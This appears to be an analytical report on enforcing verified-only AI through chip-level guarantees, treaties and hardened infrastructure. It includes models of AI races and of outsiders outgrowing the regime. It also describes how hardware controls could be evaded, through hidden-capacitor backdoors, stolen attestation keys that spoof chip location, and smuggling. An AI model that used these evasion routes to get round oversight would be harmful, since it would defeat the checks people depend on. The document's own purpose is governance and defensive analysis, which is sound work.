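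For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 5 per cent if they go only as fast as safety work allows. If racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 5 per cent a year, both do better by holding back. But one firm might still gain by racing alone, especially if it can hide its progress until release and build a large lead before its rival responds.

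The two models differ on secrecy mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other, while the firms in the newer model can. Verified-only regimes are closer to the newer model because states would watch each other for years. Transparency would then help more often than it hurt. Faster safety research would also help, although Fudenberg and Koh find that it cannot rule out a race by itself.

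### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Cheaper proofs may not make AI safer, because competitors may use the savings to build more dangerous systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this problem. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, compares the effect to cyclists taking more risks because they wear helmets. In most areas of life the added risk offsets only part of the safety benefit, but competition can make it offset the whole benefit.

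Suppose a company sells an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a new safety method halves this to 5 per cent without reducing performance. The company could keep selling the same system at the lower risk, or it could take customers from its rivals by releasing a more powerful system that carries a 10 per cent risk even with the new method. If the rivals do the same, AI systems will be better but just as dangerous as before.

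Companies are most likely to exchange extra safety for performance when they have been sacrificing performance for safety, because they can still improve their performance. Companies that care little about safety may already be close to their best possible performance, so they have little to gain from the exchange. Small improvements in safety can therefore fail to reduce the danger, while large ones bring companies to their performance limit and then reduce it. In rare cases, making safety easier to achieve could even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions this requires unlikely to hold in practice.

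Cheaper computing can do harm too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who divide computing power between performance and safety:

performance: p = B·X_p^β

safety: s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power spent on performance and safety, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as spending rises. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

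Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both performance and safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 per cent, because the added performance makes safety so much harder to achieve that the extra computing power can't make up for it. Proof search uses the same kind of computing power as unrestricted AI, so verified AI could face this problem if proofs get much harder as models become more capable.

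A government could subsidise one careful developer instead. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the developer can win the race while keeping safety high. A small subsidy can be harmful if it only makes the race closer. The result assumes a fixed reward for winning, so the subsidised developer has no reason to keep improving performance once it is far ahead.

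A binding rule that allowed only verified AI would prevent some of this, because the specification would set the permitted risk. A company that found proofs easier could build a more capable system, but that system would have to meet the same risk limit. If verification is voluntary, the company could put the resources it saves into unrestricted AI.

### ARIA's reassessment

By May 2026, Ammann thought international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow was less likely to come in time, and ARIA had turned to making society more resilient instead. The original model described the conditions under which an agreement would hold and didn't predict that states would make one, so this doesn't refute it. But in the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, Dalrymple guessed that AI would spend six or seven years being smarter than the best humans but still possible to contain. States would have to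 agree before that period ended, and then stretch it to perhaps 12 years.

The original plan already included resilience, as the condition for ending the restriction. Pursuing it first helps because a country can protect its own power grid and software without its rivals' consent. Even if no agreement is ever reached, the work reduces the damage from unrestricted AI.

Its effect on the chance of an agreement is less certain. Suppose the restriction would last 13 years, v is 0.06 and the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 0.55, more than the 0.50 a lone defector expects, so the agreement holds. If better defences reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, a lone defector expects 0.60 and the agreement fails. But if the same defences also shorten the restriction to 10 years, cooperation is worth 0.63 and the agreement holds.

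## Enforcing proof requirements through chips and international agreement

States would find it easier to keep an agreement to use only verified AI if they could quickly detect a rival who broke it. They might also be able to build the rule into the many specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Engineers could in theory design these chips to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, but no AI chip does this yet. The laws and talks of 2026 have mostly dealt with simpler matters, such as where chips are and how fast companies should develop AI.

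### How a chip could refuse unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro call such a device provably compliant hardware. Suppose a company wants to use one to run a new program that controls an electricity grid. The program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated rule, such as never issuing an order that could overload a line. A small trusted verifier on the chip checks the proof against the program and the rule. The chip runs the program only if the proof is present, concerns the right rule and is valid at every step. George Necula proposed attaching proofs to programs in 1998, under the name proof-carrying code, but for much simpler properties.

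The owner might try to open the chip and bypass the checker. Sensors would detect this and trigger the chip to erase its secret keys. Without the keys, the chip can't decrypt a protected AI model or prove to other machines that it is genuine. It might still run the owner's own programs, so some designs would also destroy part of the circuit.

Several of these parts already exist, including small proof checkers. Apple and Intel make processors with secure enclaves, which are protected areas that store keys and handle encryption. Some security devices erase their keys when tampered with. Many chips support remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it is running.

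But nobody has combined these parts into an AI chip that requires a proof of safety. Engineers have no formal model of a physical chip that would let them prove its sensors detect every possible attack, and no general way to prove that the sensors' readings are true. The rule is an even bigger problem, because most of what general-purpose AI does still has no usable specification.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

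ARIA commissioned a more detailed design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" could read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. The owner could use it only to prove claims about the chip's work, or it could be programmed to block work that breaks a rule. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner, a government or a group of states. The processor could also require a software update about every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrived.

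Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 of these chips. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and signs the count. Together, the processors could show that the total stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total or anything about the model's design.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding the hardware to existing chips, or changing only the chips' software. The first versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. FlexHEGs were still a proposal in 2025, when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described them as "conceptual hardware modules". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but think strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop.

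### Computation, location and behaviour

A limit on computation is fairly easy to define, because a chip can count operations regardless of their purpose. Location is also easy to define, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how to check it using signal delays. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a signed statement of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, or about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A slower reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic could have caused the delay.

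Safe behaviour is much harder to check. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches software for security flaws. Its owner may want to repair the flaws or exploit them, and the chip may perform the same calculations in both cases. The chip would need a safety specification and often a world model to check whether the AI is safe.

| What people want to check | What the hardware would use | What a successful check shows | Is a safety specification needed? |
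|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Signed counts of operations | Training stayed below a limit | No |
| Location | Time taken to return a signed reply | The chip is within a certain distance | No |
| Behaviour | A program, its proof and a rule | The program meets the rule | Yes |

Chips could help enforce a verified-only regime without checking any proof about a neural network. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that it runs only on approved chips and only with particular safeguards. If the safeguard were a gatekeeper, a grid operator could use a powerful model but couldn't copy it or run it without the gatekeeper. This is probably the most practical design, because the chip would only have to confirm that the right gatekeeper was running. Someone would still have to write the gatekeeper's specification, so the design would not increase coverage.

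### Chip laws and Nvidia's position

American legislation has concentrated on location. The *Chip Security Act* (US Congress, 2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would have required location checks on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It also ordered a study of further measures, including ways to check what a chip is computing. In March 2026 a House committee passed a different version 42 to 0 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). This version let the government waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that it also extended the deadline to a year and accepted periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking.

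Under the wording in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill can't be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Supporters say the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but this wording only keeps the bill from requiring them. A chip that refuses to run unproven code contains such a mechanism, so the government couldn't use the bill as worded to require provably compliant hardware.

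By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defence legislation, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this greatly increased the bill's chances of passing, though Congress still had to vote.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). An industry association that includes Nvidia later called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista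 que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November 2026, during a chip-smuggling scandal, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But Nvidia had not announced penalties for providers that failed to comply.

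Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This check would bring the chips closer to provably compliant hardware, but a valid licence wouldn't show that the AI running on the chip was safe.

### Chips already sold

New designs can't change the chips people already own. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software works on Hopper chips and the two newer generations, but it uses cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia could perhaps extend attestation to Hopper chips, since engineers have already demonstrated it on one of them, the H100. However, the owner has to install the software, and a smuggler has good reason not to.

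American prosecutors allege that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that roughly $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that the prosecutors also allege that replica servers were used to fool inspectors. If this is true, Rehman is right to worry that periodic inspections give dishonest owners time to prepare.

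A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing any hardware. The US Commerce Department introduced rules on this remote access in November 2026, but it will need information about cloud customers as well as chips to enforce them.

### How rivals could check each other's proofs

Chips could give rivals evidence about each other's AI, but each rival would want to protect its secrets. Ammann argues that proofs can help. If one state says its AI passed a safety test, its rival must either trust the testers or ask for details that the first state may want to keep secret. With a proof, the rival wouldn't have to trust the testers, and with a zero-knowledge proof, the first state could also keep its secrets.

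A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, but doesn't want to tell him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ana if he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she would be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If she answers correctly all 20 times, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ without learning the colour of either ball.

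Cryptographers have extended this idea to statements about computer programs. In principle, a state could prove that it had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing its data or the model. For a large training run, the proof would currently take far more computation than the training itself. FlexHEGs would avoid most of this computation by relying on signed records from trusted hardware.

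Ammann's argument is sound for rules that both states can define. But a state could give a valid proof about one data centre while hiding another, so rivals would also need to know where the chips are. The rivals would have to share the specification too.

### Proposals to halt or slow development

Some proposed agreements would restrict AI development until there is better evidence that it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of the limit Aguirre proposed and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for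 its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would reach the threshold for monitoring in about two weeks and the threshold for the ban in about four years. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the monitored chips, because Scher and colleagues think the technology for remote checks is still immature.

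The restrictions in MIRI's draft might end, without formal proof, once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The draft would ban a very large training run even if the developer planned to put the model behind a verified gatekeeper, but it would let people keep using existing chatbots without any proof. A regime that permitted only verified AI could allow that training run and ban the chatbots.

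The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. "Verified" means that outsiders could check whether companies were keeping to the agreement. The group wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights. This would give outsiders far more information than a zero-knowledge proof would.

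Governments have agreed to much less. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Such talks could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but they don't by themselves limit what either country develops. A few days later, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The chip bills before Congress are also meant to keep advanced chips out of China, which could make China less likely to accept American tracking technology as a neutral way to verify an agreement.

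Some AI companies have asked for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and promised, as Anthropic had, to accept outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

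Requiring companies to slow development is different from requiring proof. A company could delay a model for a year and then release it without proof, or release one immediately behind a gatekeeper that checks every action. A slower pace would give researchers more time to work on verification, but Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their promises about evaluators without proving anything.

### Secret facilities and falling computing needs

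A country could break any of these agreements by training AI in secret, and it might not need many chips. The researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers sometimes move 10,000 at a time. That many H100s running at half speed would exceed MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in just over two days. They would use perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts of electricity, no more than many factories use.

Scher and colleagues think states probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet, but expect this could change as governments realise how superintelligence would affect their power. They would track chips from the factory, combine intelligence gathering with electricity data, and reward people who report violations. Tracking is feasible because few companies can make advanced chips. But a state with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues accept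 that even strong hardware rules couldn't hold such a state to an agreement permanently.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by two-thirds each year, so after three years it would be 27 times smaller. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would then have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, which they think would directly affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a limit on computation useful for decades.

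A verified-only regime has a similar problem. If dangerous AI could run on a laptop, rules built into data-centre chips wouldn't stop it. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to govern only the AI that needs the most computation.

### Control of the rules

Whoever could change the rules on the world's AI chips would have enormous power. If every chip needed an update from the United States every three months, the American government could ban its rivals' military AI while allowing its own, or stop their chips by withholding the update. Other states would be foolish to accept this.

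Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, which would make it harder for one state to impose rules that serve only itself. But if the chips stop working without regular updates, a state with a veto could stop all of them by refusing to sign them. States could avoid this by using the hardware only to verify claims, not to block anything. They would then have less power over each other, but nothing in the chips would prevent a violation.

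Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that the current race is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good argument for some international control if superintelligence is close, but a much weaker one for giving governments these powers decades before anyone could build superintelligence.

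### Flaws in the hardware

A proof about a program offers little protection if the chip that checks it has a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. If the attacker adds it during manufacture, engineers could prove the original design correct and still receive a compromised chip.

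Attackers can also exploit mistakes in the design. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's secure enclaves, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary computer appear to be a compliant chip. That computer could then answer location checks from Kuala Lumpur while the real chip worked in China.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even mandatory location checks could make chips less secure. The risk is probably greater for features that can stop a chip, because an attacker who controlled them could shut down a whole data centre. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a similar danger with chip self-destruction. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody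 could trigger them remotely.

They would also publish the designs, let experts from rival states examine them, and take sample chips apart to check that they match the designs. These measures would make flaws harder to hide, but couldn't prove that none remain. Petrie and colleagues therefore recommend combining the chips with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. States could begin many of these long before flexHEGs are ready, and might not need flexHEGs if they trusted each other enough.

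## Whether a verified-only regime can withstand unrestricted AI

Even a well-enforced agreement would probably leave some actors running unrestricted AI, such as a state that refused to sign, a smuggling network or anyone who had already downloaded a capable model. They could attack the regime, for instance by breaking into its power grids or releasing a pathogen. They could also outgrow it peacefully by using better AI to earn more and reinvesting the profits until they controlled most of the world's resources. Proof is a strong defence against some attacks, but paying for it makes it harder for the regime to grow as fast as outsiders who don't.

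### Why a stronger attacker might gain nothing

Hackers often break into a computer by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers never intended. A defender who fixes these flaws one at a time has to find all of them, while an attacker may need only one or two. ARIA argued in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects that this advantage comes only from how people currently build software. It said that if engineers specify everything a program may do and prove that it does nothing else, there is "nothing left for the attacker to find".

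The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory because OpenSSL failed to check the length of a request. A proof of memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, rules out every flaw of this kind, so even an AI that searches a thousand times faster won't find one.

If this is right, defenders don't need AI as capable as the attackers' AI, at least for the flaws that a proof covers. Ammann adds that AI bug-finding tools help attackers as much as defenders, but that formally verified software could end the contest between them.

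### The HACMS vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the idea in a programme called HACMS, which tried to protect vehicles from remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on cars, a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. A red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, shut out its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control.

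Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was memory-safe, ignored any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and couldn't break in.

In the next, harder test, engineers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two compartments. One held verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera program, because real vehicles nearly always contain some unverified software. The red team received full administrator control of the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks it had found no way to escape the compartment or disrupt the flight of either vehicle. When it attacked from on board the quadcopter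 during a flight, the camera program failed completely, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

This is good evidence that a small amount of verified code can contain a lot of unverified code. A verified-only regime would depend on that, since no one will rewrite all the world's software. It is weaker evidence about today's attackers, because six weeks with a human red team is a modest test compared with months of attack by thousands of AI agents. The proofs hold against both, but only the human team has tested the assumptions behind them. The account also comes from people with a stake in the approach. Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, and Fisher now runs ARIA, which cites HACMS as a demonstration that formal methods can withstand attack.

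### What a proof leaves open

An attacker who can't break verified software will look for another way in. A grid operator with a verified gatekeeper would still have to worry about:

- Unverified components. The operator might keep control of the grid but lose the software that forecasts demand, much as the quadcopter lost its camera program.
- Incomplete specifications. The gatekeeper might prove that no line will overload while an attacker cuts off a hospital, if nobody wrote a rule against that.
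- Hardware. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch it. Someone who can measure a chip's power use may be able to work out its secret keys even if the program is correct.
- Suppliers. Someone could tamper with a component before the operator installs it.
- People. An employee could reveal a password, choose an unsafe setting or take a bribe.

Engineers can sometimes limit the damage an attacker does without keeping the attacker out. Late in HACMS, they added a verified monitor that kept the helicopter inside a set area. Malicious software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a dishonest maintenance worker loaded it or it came installed on a camera, although it might still have caused problems inside the area.

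A verified system can also fail because its proof rests on a mistaken assumption or covers less of the system than users think. In 2011 John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported 325 bugs that his team had found in C compilers, including a few in the partly verified compiler CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that nobody had verified and in the model of the hardware. The team found no such bugs in the verified part after six years of processor time.

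ARIA's claim about what proof can prevent excludes attacks that deceive employees, exploit bad settings, come through compromised suppliers or rely on physical measurements of chips. It estimates that the attacks its claim does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime. Even perfect proofs everywhere would therefore leave most of the cost, and some attackers would change their methods. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country £100 billion a year, of which £35 billion comes from software flaws. If proof stopped all the attacks on software flaws, but the attackers turned to fraud and bribery and did half as much damage that way, the country would save £17.5 billion and still lose £82.5 billion.

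### AI attackers and the pace of verification

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that AI was rapidly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks by itself. ARIA's call gives examples from that spring. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and its developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let attackers crash machines remotely.

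These results strengthen the case for proof, because people can no longer assume an obscure flaw will stay hidden. But attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, whereas defenders have to write a specification, prove the software correct and persuade people to install it. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether AI-written proofs are ready for an effort on the scale of Y2K, when organisations around the world repaired software that couldn't handle dates after 1999.

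ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million, are meant to test whether a verified-only regime can withstand unrestricted AI. The agency's call set out eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, a red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Possible targets include the network defences of critical infrastructure, the software that runs AI models and the proof checkers themselves. The call also encourages teams to extend proofs below the source code, towards the processor, because attackers will move to whichever layer nobody has verified. This is difficult partly because manufacturers usually describe their processors' behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

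The projects run until late 2027, and ARIA's programme page doesn't yet report any red-team results. Even if every project succeeds, most infrastructure will still run unverified software when they end. The British government is also paying for more conventional defences. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* lists £130 million for projects to protect critical infrastructure and the economy from cyberattacks.

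### Screening DNA

Biological attacks are harder to rule out by proof. Dickson argued that nobody should expect provably safe DNA-synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replied that that much detail is needed only to predict exactly how ill someone will become, not for her check on whether a virus could enter a human cell.

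Her proposed check would pair each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could interact in a way that lets the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there would be 30,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

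The check could block some gene therapies, as well as useful drugs that work by attaching to proteins on the cell's surface. Ammann therefore proposes that scientists look for an antibody that neutralises each suspicious protein. DNA companies would refuse to make a sequence only if scientists could not find such an antibody.

Ammann doesn't estimate how many useful sequences this would block. Suppose the DNA company from the earlier example, which receives a million orders a year including 100 dangerous ones, used a check that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless orders. It would refuse about 20,000 harmless orders a year, or 200 for every dangerous one. If scientists had antibodies for 90 per cent of the flagged sequences, it would refuse about 2,000 harmless orders. That might be acceptable if researchers could appeal, but it would be a heavy burden for a company that develops gene therapies.

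Ammann accepts that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. Dickson's objection still partly holds, because the guarantee would fail if the model omitted a single dangerous interaction. The check covers only infection, so it would not catch a toxin that harms people without infecting them.

A more basic limit of screening is that outsiders can buy or build a synthesis machine without it. Ammann's plan also includes monitoring for signs of an outbreak and producing the stored antibodies where patients are treated. These measures would help no matter who made the virus, and they don't depend on a proof. Britain's £600 million package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for tools to counter pathogens.

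### Outgrowing the regime

Outsiders could end up in control without attacking anyone. The usual argument that they wouldn't comes from game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt a player, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to competition between people and AI that doesn't share their goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources can gain about as much with an equivalent one. If so, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should get about 99 per cent of the influence. They don't have to decide in advance how to use that influence, because money, knowledge and computing power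 are useful for almost any goal.

A verified-only actor might violate this assumption even if it understood its rivals' strategy perfectly, because its own rules could prevent it from copying much of that strategy. Suppose an unrestricted AI runs a trading company, where it chooses products, plans deliveries, negotiates with suppliers, writes advertisements and hires managers. A verified competitor could also use AI to plan deliveries, but not to negotiate or advertise, because nobody can write a usable specification for those tasks. It would also adopt new strategies late, since engineers would have to model them first.

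Small differences in growth become very large over time. Suppose unrestricted actors start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and grow by 50 per cent a year, while everyone else uses verified AI and grows by 20 per cent. The outsiders' resources then grow by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, each year relative to the regime's. They start 99 times smaller, so the time to parity is

ln(99) / ln(1.25) ≈ 21 years

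If the outsiders grow by 100 per cent a year, they reach parity in about nine years.

| Years from the start | Outsiders' share at 50% growth | Outsiders' share at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 9% | 63% |
| 15 | 22% | 96% |
| 20 | 47% | More than 99% |

A temporary regime could survive the slower case, in which outsiders would hold about 16 per cent of all resources when a 13-year restriction ended. In the faster case they would hold 89 per cent by then, and the regime would have lost long before it could lift the restriction.

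Cutting the outsiders' starting share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would delay parity in the slower case by only ten years, from 21 to 31. Raising the regime's growth from 20 to 30 per cent, with the outsiders still starting at 1 per cent, would delay it slightly more, to 32 years. If both sides grew equally fast, the outsiders would stay at 1 per cent, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies.

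The example leaves out several things that would help the regime. No large economy has grown by 50 per cent a year for long, and a small group of outsiders would probably run short of chips, electricity and workers. The regime could make those shortages worse by refusing to trade or, if its controls on chips worked, shut down the outsiders' AI. Unrestricted AI could also cause accidents. If accidents destroyed half the outsiders' resources once a decade, they would take about 30 years to reach parity in the slower case.

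The example also leaves out factors that favour the outsiders. They could win a war or make other countries depend on them with less than half of the world's resources. People inside the regime could also invest with them for a better return. If investors moved 1 per cent of the regime's resources to the outsiders in the first year, the outsiders' share would almost double, and parity would come about three years sooner. If an accident among the outsiders also harmed people inside the regime, the outsiders' losses would help the regime less. The example still shows that a regime with a lasting growth disadvantage needs some way to limit the outsiders or a date when the restriction ends, but it doesn't predict when a regime would fail.

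### How long a leader's restraint would matter

Open-weight models make outsiders harder to limit, because anyone can download and run them without a gatekeeper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose the leading developer builds a model that can attack power grids and releases it only behind a gatekeeper. If the gap stays the same, outsiders will have a similar model about four months later, and nobody can recall it once people have copied the weights.

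The leader's restraint might gain more time than that. If open-weight developers learn partly from the outputs of closed models, a gatekeeper that limits those outputs could slow them down. The average gap in general capability also doesn't show how far behind open models are at a particular dangerous task. And outsiders who have the weights still need chips to run many copies. But four months is an average, and one developer could eliminate the gap immediately by releasing its best model openly.

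Four months is enough time for the leader to search important software for flaws and help its owners repair them, and for two of ARIA's eight-week cycles. It is far too short to verify a country's infrastructure, and much shorter than the decade or more for which Dalrymple hoped states would hold back. Restraint by the leader alone can therefore give defenders a useful head start, but a lasting regime would have to include the developers of open-weight models.

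### Hardening, defending and keeping a reserve

The most reliable response to attack is to harden infrastructure in advance, because a verified component still resists the attacks its proof covers even when attackers get better AI. HACMS suggests starting with the code that separates critical systems from everything else, so that one failure doesn't spread. But hardening protects only the systems engineers have already worked on, and it doesn't stop those outside the regime from growing faster.

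A regime could also use verified AI to respond to attacks as they happen. The model behind the gatekeeper can be as capable as the attackers' model. Suppose the gatekeeper's model detects an intruder in a grid operator's network and proposes disconnecting 40 computers. If engineers have prepared a specification, the gatekeeper can check that the grid will keep running without those computers and approve the proposal in seconds. Engineers could prepare similar specifications for restoring backups and cancelling stolen passwords.

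Attackers would then concentrate on decisions that nobody can specify, such as whether an urgent message from the chief executive is genuine. They could also feed false measurements to the monitor so that it kept switching the grid to its less efficient backup controller. Infrastructure would therefore still need to be hardened, though verified defence is a good addition.

The remaining option is to keep a small reserve of unrestricted AI for emergencies. It could investigate an unfamiliar attack or advise on a new pathogen without waiting for a specification. However, the regime exists because its members think unrestricted AI is too dangerous to use, and the reserve would have to be nearly as capable as the outsiders' AI to be worth keeping. Every government would also have a reason to declare an emergency, since doing so would let it use unrestricted AI.

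Whether a small reserve is much safer than general use depends on the kind of danger. Suppose each unrestricted system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the risks are independent, 1,000 systems have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a year, and 10 have a 1 per cent chance. But if the danger comes from a flaw that every copy shares, or from a thief who needs to steal only one, 10 systems could be nearly as dangerous as 1,000. Rivals would also find it hard to tell a reserve from preparations to break the agreement, so each would want a reserve at least as large as the others'.

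A reserve wouldn't solve the growth problem either. If the regime used it only in emergencies, the rest of the economy would still grow by 20 per cent a year. If the regime let the reserve earn and reinvest as freely as the outsiders do, the reserve would grow by 50 per cent a year. Starting from 1 per cent of the regime's resources, it would be as large as the rest of the regime in about 21 years.
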